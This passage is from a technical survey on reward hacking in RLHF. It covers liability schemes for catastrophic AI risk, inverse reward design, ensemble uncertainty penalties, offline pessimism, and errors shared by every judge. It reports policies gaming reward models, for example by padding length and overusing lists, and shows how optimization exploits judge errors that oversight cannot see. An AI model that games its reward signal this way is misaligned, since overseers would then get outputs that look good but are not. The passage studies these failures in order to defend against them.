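Courts can wait until harm has happened and is easier to see. Liability then works like a tax that the developer expects to pay later. But the worst harms from advanced AI could be too large for any company to pay for, or could leave no working court to collect the money. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, calls such risks uninsurable and proposes that courts charge for them through punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. These damages would not require proof of malice or recklessness. Weil combines them with strict liability, under which developers pay even if they took reasonable care, and with compulsory insurance.

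To see what a court would have to know, let releasing a system carry a probability p of a catastrophe costing H, and a probability q of a near miss for which the developer can be sued. To make the developer face the full expected cost of the catastrophe, the extra damages in a near miss must be

D = pH / q

If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, its expected cost is $1 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 1 in 100, the damages should be $1 billion divided by 1/100, or $100 billion. This formula doesn't use the harm done by the near miss itself, which the court might find was $50 million. The award falls to $10 billion if the chance of catastrophe is really 1 in 100,000 and rises to $1 trillion if it is 1 in 1,000, and the court's evidence about the accident may fit all three probabilities.

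So punitive damages still require an estimate of the unmeasured risk, but the court makes it instead of the regulator. Waiting does help somewhat, because investigators can learn from a near miss what failed and what stopped the damage from spreading, and both bear on p. As with a pollution tax, the court also knows at least that the charge should be positive.

Developers could respond by preventing the near misses rather than the catastrophe. A filter that blocks small, embarrassing failures might reduce q without changing p. To address this, Weil would concentrate the damages on the kinds of harm whose prevention would also do most to reduce the larger risk. That also requires estimating how closely the risk of those harms tracks the risk of catastrophe.

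Insolvency limits how much liability can deter a developer. A developer worth $20 billion with a 1% chance of facing a $100 billion award expects to pay $200 million instead of $1 billion, because it can lose only what it has. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that parties who cannot pay for the harm they may cause take too little care and buy too little insurance. Compulsory insurance increases the damages that can be paid and gives insurers a reason to investigate the risk before they set a premium, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion. Delay also weakens the incentive. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar of damages due in ten years is worth about 39 cents today, and the company may not exist by then.

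The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft also provides for government evaluators inside AI companies, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Ordinary compensation under such a rule would cover the $50 million in the example but not the billion dollars of expected catastrophic harm, which Weil's proposal is meant to cover.

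### Pricing only the harms that can be calculated

All these schemes put a price on some effects and leave others out. Critics object that a partial price can be worse than none. For example, an AI service that answers medical questions might earn its developer $3 per user, while its documented mistakes do $4 of harm. It might also do $10 of good that nobody can measure, by getting worried people to see a doctor sooner. A $4 tax per user would lead the developer to close the service, and society would lose $9 per user.

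Defenders of partial pricing can accept this case and deny that it is typical. The unmeasured effect might just as well be $10 of harm, because some people trust the answers and stay at home. If the two are equally likely, the service loses society $1 per user on average, and a tax that closes it is justified. On this view, the objection holds only if there is some evidence that the unmeasured effects run against the measured ones and are larger.

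The critics reply that the omitted effects can matter even if they average zero. In the example, the tax gains $11 per user in one case and loses $9 in the other, so learning which case holds would be worth far more than the $1 average gain from taxing without knowing. This is a good reason to investigate before closing the service, but a weaker reason to leave the documented harm untaxed in the meantime, unless closing the service would be hard to reverse.

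Holmström and Milgrom's example of the teacher supports the critics better, because there the unmeasured effect depends on the price itself. If a tax on documented mistakes leads the developer to make answers so vague that nobody can prove them wrong, measured harm falls and unmeasured harm rises. The regulator cannot predict that response from an average taken before the tax. Partial pricing is safest where the taxed party has few ways to shift harm into forms that aren't measured, as with a factory that can only burn less coal. It is less safe for a system trained on millions of scored outputs, which has many more ways to do so.

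## How uncertainty penalties work

An overseer who cannot estimate the gap can instead penalize outputs whose proxy scores are uncertain, hoping that these include the outputs the proxy overrates most. These methods differ in how they estimate uncertainty and how much they penalize it.

### The stated reward as evidence

An early version came from robotics. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as the definition. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects only dirt and grass, and she wants the robot to keep off the grass. The robot later meets lava, which Alice's reward doesn't penalize, so a robot that simply maximizes that reward drives straight through the lava.

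The alternative depends on an assumption about designers. Alice is more likely to write down a reward if it produces good behavior, by her real standards, in the environment she has in mind. In symbols,

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ̃)

Here w̃ is the set of weights that Alice wrote for features such as grass and dirt, and w is the set she wants. φ̃ counts how often the robot meets each feature on the training maps when it follows w̃, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w. The training maps contain no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero, the weight on lava drops out, and Alice's choice of reward provides no evidence about lava.

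If the robot simply averaged over the possible rewards, that doubt would not affect its actions. Suppose a step on lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. The average is 0, so the robot takes the short cut across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of possible rewards and had the robot plan for the worst of them, so it goes around the lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) tried both planning for the worst of 100 sampled rewards and subtracting 100 times the variance of each state's reward.

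Planning for the worst case requires a reference point, because only differences between rewards matter. If the designer of the method sets the value of one action to zero under every sampled reward, the robot will choose that action unless all the samples favor another. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting the value of the average behavior on the training maps to zero. The robot then falls back on behavior similar to what Alice had already seen.

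In the main experiment, lava covered 5% of the test maps. The robot entered the lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had only 50 raw sensor readings and no lava detector. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and the target.

The robot improves on the stated reward by also considering which terrains Alice had in mind when she wrote it. This shows where her reward is untested, but not whether the untested terrain is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would therefore avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. They also note that the true reward, or something close to it, has to be among the candidates, and that their model of Alice's mistakes leaves out systematic bias.

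### Three ways to combine several scores

For language models, the usual measure of doubt is disagreement within an *ensemble*, which is a set of reward models or judges that score the same output. Thomas Coste and colleagues introduced three rules for combining the scores r₁, …, r_K of an ensemble with K members:

- the mean, μ̂ = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K;
- the worst case, which is the lowest of the K scores;
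- the uncertainty-weighted score, μ̂ − λσ̂², where σ̂² = Σ(rᵢ − μ̂)² / (K − 1) is the sample variance.

Three judges might score the reports like this:

| Report | Judges' scores | Mean | Lowest score | Sample variance | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 10, 10, 7 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 7.5 |

C ranks first by the mean. B ranks first under the worst-case rule, and also under the uncertainty-weighted rule for any λ above 1/3. B is the right choice if C's data are invented.

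But C's penalized score of 7.5 is far above its true value of 2. The penalty works here because one judge had doubts, and it would have been just as large if the data had been genuine and C had been worth 9. If all three judges had given C a 9, C would have won under every rule.

### One expression behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive all three rules from a single formula in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They replace an output's score with a probability distribution p over its possible rewards. An ensemble approximates p by assigning equal probability to each member's score.

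They then imagine an adversary who can swap p for a less favorable distribution Q. The adversary wants the average reward under Q to be low, but has to pay β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from p. The penalized score is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

Setting the derivative to zero, while requiring the probabilities in Q to add up to 1, gives the adversary's best choice:

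Q*(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[e^(−r/β)]

The adversary therefore shifts probability toward low rewards. Taking logarithms gives log(Q*/p) = −r/β − log C. The divergence is the average of this quantity under Q*, so the adversary pays −E_Q*[r] − β log C. Adding the average reward, E_Q*[r], cancels the first term and leaves

r̃ = −β · log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

When β is very large, the adversary cannot afford to change anything and r̃ is the mean. As β approaches zero, changes become free, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest reward, and r̃ becomes the worst case. Between these extremes, the formula expands into

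r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

where μ is the mean of p, σ² its variance and κ₃ a measure of its skew. If p is a normal (Gaussian) distribution, every term after the variance is zero, so r̃ is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). That is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β).

The coefficient of 0.5 in the table corresponds to a β of 1. At that value, the adversary raises the probability of C's lowest score from 33% to 91%. The average falls to 7.27, and adding the adversary's penalty of 0.73 gives a total of 8.00. C therefore nearly ties with B under the exact formula, although it was half a point behind under the uncertainty-weighted rule. Nearly all of the difference arises because the sample variance divides by K − 1, which gives 3, whereas three equally likely scores have a variance of 2.

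The exact formula also depends on the direction of the disagreement. If the judges had given C scores of 11, 8 and 8, the mean and variance would be unchanged, and the uncertainty-weighted score would still be 7.5. The exact formula would give 8.38, because it penalizes one unusually high score less than one unusually low score. With C's original scores and a β of 0.5, the uncertainty-weighted rule gives 6, which is lower than any judge's score, while the exact formula gives 7.55.

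Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the simpler rule for small ensembles, because it is hard to infer the shape of a distribution from a few scores. Even an estimate of the variance has a typical error of about 71% of the true value with five members and, by the same formula, 100% with three.

The derivation leaves the overseer two choices. The first is the value of β for the adversary, which fixes λ. In RLHF, β already stands for the strength of the penalty that keeps a policy close to its *reference policy*, a trusted earlier version. Hahami and colleagues use the same number for the adversary but note that the two need not match. The second choice is whether to imagine an adversary at all. Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula from Bayesian inference, β · log E_p[e^(r/β)], in which uncertainty raises the score, so uncertainty alone doesn't call for a penalty. With a β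 of 1, this formula gives C a score of 9.62.

### Where the measure of doubt comes from

The most direct way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and compare their scores. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten on the same data with the same settings, and they gave widely different scores to a single answer about who created Superman. Preference data are scarce compared with the text that language models learn from, and training involves chance, so each run produces a slightly different reward model.

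Banerjee and colleagues used the variance to decide how strongly to keep a policy close to its original behavior on each answer. They trained 80 small language models this way and 80 without the variance, then scored the results with a larger reward model that stood in for the true reward. Of the models trained with the variance, 5% ended up worse than the original model, compared with 29% of those trained without it. Average performance was about the same in both groups.

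In their other tests, Banerjee and colleagues used a language model as a judge, which gave a range of plausible scores for each answer. They drew the training score at random from that range and defined the true reward as its midpoint. In one case, the share of policies that did worse than the original fell from 36% to 7%. But defining the true reward as the midpoint guarantees that the judge's errors average zero on every answer. The tests therefore measure protection against noise, and would not have detected a judge whose whole range was too high.

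A *Bayesian last layer* estimates uncertainty with one model. The final layer of a reward model multiplies each feature of an answer by a weight and adds the results. The Bayesian version keeps a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. If φ is the list of features and Σ describes the uncertainty in the weights, the variance of the score is φᵀΣφ. For example, if the weight on citations has a standard deviation of 0.2, the resulting standard deviation in the score is 0.2 for a report with one citation and 2 for a report with ten. The score's distribution is Gaussian, so Hahami and colleagues' simple formula is exact, and the extra computation is small.

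Doubt can also come from how unusual an answer is. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to keep only those features of an answer that help predict human preferences. They recorded the average μ and the covariance Σ of these features across answers from the language model before reinforcement learning. A new answer with features s then has the *Mahalanobis distance*

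D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

which measures how far the answer lies from the average in units of the usual spread in each direction. During training, the policy receives the reward minus γD, where γ sets the weight of the penalty. Miao and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a form of pessimism about rewards within their feature space.

GPT-4 compared answers from two versions of Llama 2, an open language model, one trained with the penalty and one without it. On prompts about helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the penalized version's answers 28% of the time and the other version's 24% of the time, and the rest were ties. On prompts about harmlessness, it preferred the penalized version's answers 39% of the time and the other version's 16% of the time.

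A large distance shows only that an answer is unusual, and an unusually good answer would be far from the average too. Miao and colleagues had grounds for penalizing distance because the examples GPT-4 labeled as reward hacking lay much farther out than normal answers. The same pattern did not appear in the features of an ordinary reward model. GPT-4's labels covered common forms of hacking, so they are weaker evidence about forms nobody has described.

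### The guarantee for pessimism

The strongest theoretical support comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything new. A system might learn to choose treatments from hospital records, for example. When a system can experiment, designers often add a bonus for uncertainty so that it explores. Offline, they reverse the sign. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the pessimistic estimate of the value of action a in state s as

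Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + P̂V̂(s, a) − Γ(s, a)

where r̂ is the estimated immediate reward, P̂V̂ is the estimated value of whatever follows, and Γ is a penalty that grows as the records become thinner.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) distinguishes two ways poor records cause bad decisions. First, the records may not cover the best course of action, as when no doctor has tried the best drug, and no method can fix this. Second, a poor option may look good by chance, as when two patients took a useless drug and both happened to recover. Pessimism protects against the second problem by giving a large penalty to a drug that only two patients have taken.

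Their guarantee holds if Γ is an *uncertainty quantifier*, meaning that, with high probability, the error in the estimated value is no larger than Γ for every state and action at once. The pessimistic policy then loses at most twice the total penalty that the best policy would incur along its path. For problems with a linear structure, no method can do much better with the same records.

The proof is short when there is only one decision to make. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets* (2022) gives the main step. Let L(y) = U(y) − Γ(y) be the pessimistic score of output y, let y* be the truly best output, and let ŷ be the one with the highest pessimistic score. The loss from choosing ŷ is

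V(y*) − V(ŷ) = [V(y*) − L(y*)] + [L(y*) − L(ŷ)] + [L(ŷ) − V(ŷ)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because ŷ has the highest pessimistic score. The last bracket cannot be positive either if L never exceeds the true value. The loss is therefore at most V(y*) − L(y*), which is no more than 2Γ(y*), so the bound no longer depends on uncertainty about any other output.

The theorem's bound depends on L never exceeding the true value. In the false world, B scores 8 and C scores 9, but their true values are 7 and 2, so Γ must be at least 1 for B and at least 7 for C. With exactly those penalties, L is 7 for B and 2 for C, and the overseer correctly chooses B. But the judges' disagreement gave C a penalty of only 1.5. If B's penalty is still 1, C wins by 7.5 to 7, and the loss is 5, even though the theorem seemed to limit it to 2.

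The overseer now needs the missing information to choose Γ. A valid penalty for C has to be at least as large as the gap on C. An upper bound is easier to find than the gap itself, and an overseer can always get a valid one by making every penalty enormous. But if all the penalties are large enough to cover C's invented data, the guarantee for B becomes worthless too. A useful penalty has to be large for C and small for B, which requires evidence about how their errors differ.

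### Records of the true reward

Jin and colleagues can prove that their penalty is valid because they assume the records are *compliant*, which means that the recorded rewards come from the true reward function. The person who collected the records may have chosen actions in any way, even to mislead. Under this assumption, more records bring the estimate closer to the truth at a known rate. For a single option with rewards between 0 and 1, a standard bound puts the average of 100 independent observations within 0.14 of the truth with 95% confidence, and the average of 10,000 within 0.014.

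In RLHF, the records usually contain raters' judgments. If the raters cannot see that C's data are invented, each further rating of reports like C brings the estimate closer to 9 and the penalty closer to zero. The mathematics is still correct, but it now guarantees that the policy will do well by the raters' standard. Jin and colleagues had to make some assumption of this kind, because no theorem can connect records to a reward that did not influence them.

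Newer theory for preference data has the same foundation. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) divides the comparisons into separate parts and trains a policy directly on each, without a reward model. It then combines the policies by giving each answer a probability based on the policy least favorable to it. The bound on the loss shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, and it requires the data to cover only the benchmark policy. It assumes that the list of prompts and answers is finite and that the true reward generates the preference labels, apart from random noise.

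The method also worked in practice. With ordinary training on preferences, the rate at which a model's answers beat the original model's rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. With a large enough ensemble, the rate rose and stayed up. It peaked at 76% for a Llama model and 87% for a Mistral model, compared with 71% and 83% for the stronger of two rival methods. Too many members worsened the results for two of the models because each member learned from less data. Barla and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest ensemble that still makes the estimates pessimistic.

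### Uncertainty as a stand-in for the gap

Singha sets out to minimize the average absolute gap and makes its link with uncertainty explicit. The agent never observes the true reward, so Singha assumes that the expected absolute gap is no larger than some increasing function of two uncertainties. One, σ_m, is the disagreement among several estimates of an action's value. The other, σ_h, is the disagreement among annotators. The agent then chooses the action with the highest

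J = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

where μ is the average estimated value and λ, α and β are fixed weights. In the experiments, λ is 2 and the other two are 0.5, so an action with an estimated value of 9 and an uncertainty of 1 from each source scores 3.

Dividing by the uncertainty moves values toward zero, so it lowers positive values but raises negative ones. With the same uncertainties, an action with a value of −9 would score −3 and rank above one with a certain value of −4. Singha's proof that more uncertainty always lowers the score covers only positive values. A separate proof shows that training with discounted rewards settles on a single answer, but not that this answer is close to the best policy for the true reward.

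The main tests used grids in which an agent had to reach a goal worth 10 points. "Trap" squares added 4 points each to the observed reward but lowered the true reward. On the largest grid, a standard learning method visited traps about 4,290 times over the last 100 episodes. Singha's method visited them 274 times, or 94% fewer. Three cautious methods did no better than the standard one.

A test on the smallest grid measured the effect of each part of the method. Estimating both uncertainties without acting on them reduced trap visits only slightly, from 16.2 to 13.5. Discounting by the disagreement among value estimates reduced them to 4, discounting by the annotators' disagreement reduced them to 9, and using both discounts reduced them to about zero.

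The figures for the gap itself are less convincing. On the smallest grid, the method's average return was 9.1 by the observed reward and −4.0 by the true one. Singha reports a remaining gap of 3.2, but these averages differ by 13.1, and the average absolute difference cannot be smaller than that. The standard method's gap was 77.6, so the reduction is at most 83%, not the reported 96%. The two returns are also hard to reconcile. An agent loses 0.1 points per step, so it would score about 9.1 if it reached the goal in ten steps, and −4.0 if it used all 40 steps without reaching it.

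The simulated annotators matter more for the question of circularity. According to the formulas in the appendix, each annotator reports the true reward plus random noise. For two of them, the noise has a constant standard deviation, 0.1 for one and 0.3 for the other. For the third, it is 0.2 on ordinary squares and 1.0 on traps. The experiment therefore builds in greater disagreement on traps. The agent never sees the true reward, but it receives a signal derived from that reward.

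An overseer with such annotators would not need an uncertainty penalty, because it could simply train on the average of their three annotations. On a trap, that average is typically off by about 0.35, while the observed reward is too high by more than 4 points.

### Limited data, noisy labels and missing concepts

A scorer can be uncertain because it was trained on too few examples. Members of an ensemble then give different scores where data is sparse, and they disagree less as they are trained on more data. An uncertainty penalty suits this case best because it discourages the policy from exploiting scores based on little evidence, and it shrinks as more evidence is added.

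Noisy labels produce disagreement that more data will not remove. If half of all readers rate a report on a contested subject 10 and half rate it 6, the ratings have a mean of 8 and a variance of 4. After 10,000 ratings, the average is accurate to about 0.02, yet subtracting half the variance of the ratings would still reduce the report's score to 6. The overseer may have good reasons to avoid outputs that divide people, but that is a decision about the true objective, not a correction for a gap in the proxy. Singha adds the two sorts of uncertainty, so the agent cannot distinguish a controversial action from an unfamiliar one.

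The most dangerous error leaves no disagreement among the members of an ensemble. It arises when no setting of the scorer's parameters would match the truth. Suppose a report's value rises by one point per page up to five pages, then falls by one point per page, reaching zero at ten. A scorer that can only fit a straight line to reports of all lengths from zero to ten pages will fit a flat line at 2.5, which overrates a ten-page report by 2.5 points. With more data, all the members of an ensemble converge on the same flat line, so the penalty shrinks to zero while the gap stays the same.

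A reward model that reads only the text of report C is in this position, because the text would be the same whether the report was sound or false. A Bayesian last layer represents uncertainty only about the weights on its features, and none of those features records whether anyone collected the data.

To find out which kind of uncertainty is present, an overseer can check whether the measure of doubt is *calibrated*, meaning that outputs with large stated uncertainties have large errors. Hahami and colleagues make calibration a condition for using their formula. They point out that ordinary preference training damages it, because a rater who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure produce the same label. They propose recording each rater's degree of confidence and training the reward model to predict it. The model would then predict its raters better, but checking it against the truth would still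 require measured true values. It could predict exactly how confident the raters will be about report C without detecting that the report's data are false.

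## Errors that every judge shares

If three judges all give report C a 9 because none of them can tell that its data are invented, no penalty on disagreement will lower C's score, however heavy it is. C will still beat report B, which scores 8.

A *shared error* is a mistake that every member of an ensemble makes on the same output. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) work out what disagreement among members can reveal about such errors and how much damage the errors do when a system searches for high scores.

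### Shared and individual errors

In a simple version of their model, judge j gives an output the score

rⱼ = V + bⱼ + c + uⱼ

Here V is the true value, and bⱼ is judge j's leniency on a particular prompt. This leniency is the same for every answer to that prompt, so it cannot change which answer wins. The shared error c varies between answers but is the same for every judge, while the individual error uⱼ is specific to judge j.

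Suppose these errors are independent of one another and average zero, and all judges are equally lenient. For a panel of J judges,

error variance of the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u)

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. Adding judges shrinks the effect of individual errors toward zero but leaves Var(c) untouched, and Var(c) does not appear in the formula for disagreement at all.

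The table compares two panels of four judges. Every judge has an error variance of 4. The last column gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate. For a panel of J judges, this number is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors.

| Errors | Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Equivalent independent judges |
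|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Mostly individual | 0.4 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

The panel with nine times as much disagreement has about a third of the error. In this model, the error variance of the average plus the expected disagreement equals the error variance of a single judge. So among panels of equally accurate judges, the one that disagrees more gives the better average.

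An uncertainty penalty has a similar weakness, although it compares outputs rather than panels. If shared and individual errors are independent, the judges' disagreement about an output carries no information about their shared error. If the individual errors are also normally distributed with the same variance on every output, disagreement carries no information about the error in the average score either, and subtracting it only adds noise to the ranking. The penalty can help when errors are larger on some outputs than on others, because wide disagreement then indicates which outputs the judges score less reliably.

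### Why the judges' scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the judges' scores can recover a shared error that varies between answers. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each answer and averages zero over the answers the system produces. Each score is a true value plus an error, so adding h to every answer's true value and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. The judges' disagreement is also unchanged, but the error in their average score has changed by h.

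For example, suppose every judge gives reports A, B and C scores of 6, 8 and 9. These scores could be correct. But the reports could instead be worth 7, 9 and 7, so that h is +1, +1 and −2, and every judge underrates A and B by one point and overrates C by two. The overseer sees the same scores in both cases but should choose C in the first and B in the second. Requiring h to average zero only rules out adding a constant to every value, which would not change the ranking.

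This is the earlier two-worlds argument applied to a panel, and it holds for any number of judges and any way of combining their scores. To tell the two worlds apart, the overseer needs either a measurement from outside the panel or an assumption about the structure of the errors. A method called CARE models the judges' scores as a mixture of quality and shared influences, and it can separate the two without correct labels if that model is right. The overseer cannot confirm the model from the scores alone, because a different shared error would fit them equally well.

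### How searching exploits the error

Suppose a system writes K answers and the overseer keeps the one with the highest average score. As in the optimizer's curse, this choice favors answers that the panel overrates. Let v be the error variance of the average score, and assume that very large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. Afrin and Shihab show that the panel overstates the chosen answer by an expected amount of at most

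√(2v · log K)

plus the panel's average leniency on the prompt. The expected loss of true value, compared with the best of the K answers, is at most twice this square root.

The proof bounds the largest of the K errors, since the chosen answer's error cannot exceed it. Let zₖ be the error on answer k and let t be any positive number. Then exp(t · max z) is at most the sum of the K terms exp(t · zₖ), and the assumption about large errors limits the expected value of each term to exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms gives

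E[max z] ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 log K / v), which gives the bound.

The bound grows slowly with the number of answers searched. When v is 1, it is 2.63 for 32 answers and about twice that for a million. But extra judges may not add much protection. Suppose each judge has an error variance of 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.65. Using eight judges instead of one reduces v to 0.69 and the bound for 32 answers to 2.19. Searching about 150 answers instead of 32 raises it back to 2.63.

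If very large errors are more common than the theorem assumes, the overstatement can exceed the bound. The theorem also covers a search that responds to earlier scores, but only if the panel's errors still average zero on each new answer, given everything that came before. This condition fails when a system finds a weakness in the judges and keeps exploiting it.

Afrin and Shihab checked the mathematics by simulating 50,000 prompts for each of 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of answers. No average exceeded its bound. The overstatement reached at most 56% of its bound and the loss of true value at most 12% of its own, so the guarantee about true value is very loose. The simulated errors were normally distributed, so the test does not show that real judges meet the assumptions.

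### Two anchors with independent errors

To measure the error that all the judges share, an overseer needs an external anchor, such as an audit or an answer key, but anchors are usually noisy too. Let z be the real error in the panel's average score and η the error in the anchor. Subtracting the anchor from the average gives an apparent error of z − η. If z and η are independent, the variance of this apparent error is Var(z) + Var(η), which overstates the variance of the real error by Var(η). The anchor's noise looks exactly like a shared error because the overseer subtracts the same inaccurate figure from every judge's score.

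A second anchor solves this problem. The covariance between the two apparent errors is

Cov(z − η₁, z − η₂) = Var(z) − Cov(z, η₂) − Cov(η₁, z) + Cov(η₁, η₂)

If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the panel's, only Var(z) remains. The overseer can then find Var(c) by subtracting the part due to individual errors, which equals the expected disagreement divided by J − 1. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625 and each anchor's noise had a variance of 1, one anchor gave an estimate of 1.626 and two gave 0.623.

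Garrabrant had suggested a related use for a second proxy when discussing regressional Goodhart. If two proxies have independent errors, the overseer can choose outputs by one and use the other to estimate their value. The second proxy played no part in the choice, so the choice does not favor outputs that it overrates. One independent proxy is enough to estimate the average gap, because its noise averages out over many outputs. Estimating the variance of the gap takes two independent proxies, because the noise in a single proxy would inflate the estimate.

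Both methods describe a group of outputs. With two anchors, an overseer could learn that the panel's errors are too large for a safe search over a thousand answers. To learn that C is the overrated report, the overseer would have to apply an anchor to C itself.

The independence assumption is also hard to meet. If an anchor tends to make the same mistakes as the panel, the covariance between their errors is positive and the estimate is too low. An anchor that made exactly the panel's mistakes would give an estimate of zero, however bad the mistakes were.

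Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, Llama and Mistral, as possible anchors. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where each model tended to favor answers that the other ranked low. They cannot both be good measures of quality on open-ended prompts, where an overseer most needs an anchor because no answer key exists.

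Even good anchors require a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee that replaces the assumption about large errors with a fixed range for the scores. They tested it on 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, with the answer key as one anchor. In all 855 combinations of judges, rules and search sizes, the guaranteed limit was no tighter than the limit already implied by the range of the scores. The median estimate of the variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. They calculate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

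### What ensembles achieve

Averaging still removes individual errors, which can help. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its average score approaches the performance of a policy trained on the mean reward across all possible training runs. Their bound on the expected difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models, so quadrupling n halves the bound. A larger ensemble therefore approaches the ideal policy if that mean reward equals the true objective, but approaches a biased policy if the training process is biased. Suppose training runs overrate C by seven points on average, with a standard deviation of two points between runs. Averaging 100 models reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 points but leaves C overrated by seven.

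The first experiments using ensembles against overoptimization in RLHF were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) followed Gao and colleagues in treating a large reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

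Selecting the best of up to 12,500 answers with an ensemble of reward models, rather than a single one, raised the final true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules prevented the usual decline in true reward, but the plain average did not when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced the decline, but preventing it also required a small penalty for departing from the original policy.

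These conditions favored ensembles. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, and the large model was right by definition, so the labels contained no systematic mistake for all five models to learn.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a more mixed conclusion. They pretrained a T5 language model five times from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each copy into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. These 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when one selected the best of several answers, the others gave its choices lower scores, especially the models from a different pretraining run.

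An ensemble whose members came from separate pretraining runs therefore worked better. On Reddit posts, summaries chosen by a single reward model of the largest of the three sizes beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. Five members from one pretraining run raised the figure to 87.3%, and five from separate runs raised it to 90%. These ensembles averaged their members' scores. Taking the lowest score instead, or subtracting the standard deviation from the average, made little difference, and the plain average was usually the best method or close to it.

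Even the more diverse ensembles failed to prevent several kinds of reward hacking:

- the share of an assistant's answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data;
- summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the original post;
- summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

All the ensemble members rewarded these changes, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the cases they were trained to separate, but far from the training data all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. Optimization pushes a policy toward those unfamiliar outputs.

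Their evaluations also show how an anchor can share a panel's errors. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. A separate language model that was not trained on those data detected more reward hacking, and it showed answers getting worse as the policy moved further from its starting point.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) had already tested directly whether disagreement tracks error. They trained ensembles from one pretrained language model to predict which of two summaries people prefer. To measure error, they trained another model on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as correct. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. In a separate test on human labels, they used the ensemble's disagreement to choose 4,096 comparisons to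 train it on, which worked no better than choosing at random. They suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because all had started from the same model.

Newer tests suggest that most of the benefit of using several judges comes from averaging their scores, and that penalizing disagreement adds little. Afrin and Shihab gave five reward models, from three model families, 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics test problems. A small language model had written the answers, and at least one was correct on about 37% of the problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer on 12 problems. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement gave 13, as did using the lowest of the five scores instead of the average, but a difference of one problem is well within chance. Using all five judges improved the success rate by about 3 percentage points over single judges,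 with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points.

In a broader test, also with 32 answers per prompt, a separate reward model served as the standard. Going from one judge to four cut the overstatement of the chosen answer from 1.19 to 0.80 for one system and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The loss of quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first system and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second. The four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Because the single judge was also on the larger panel, part of the improvement may come from which judges were added rather than how many.

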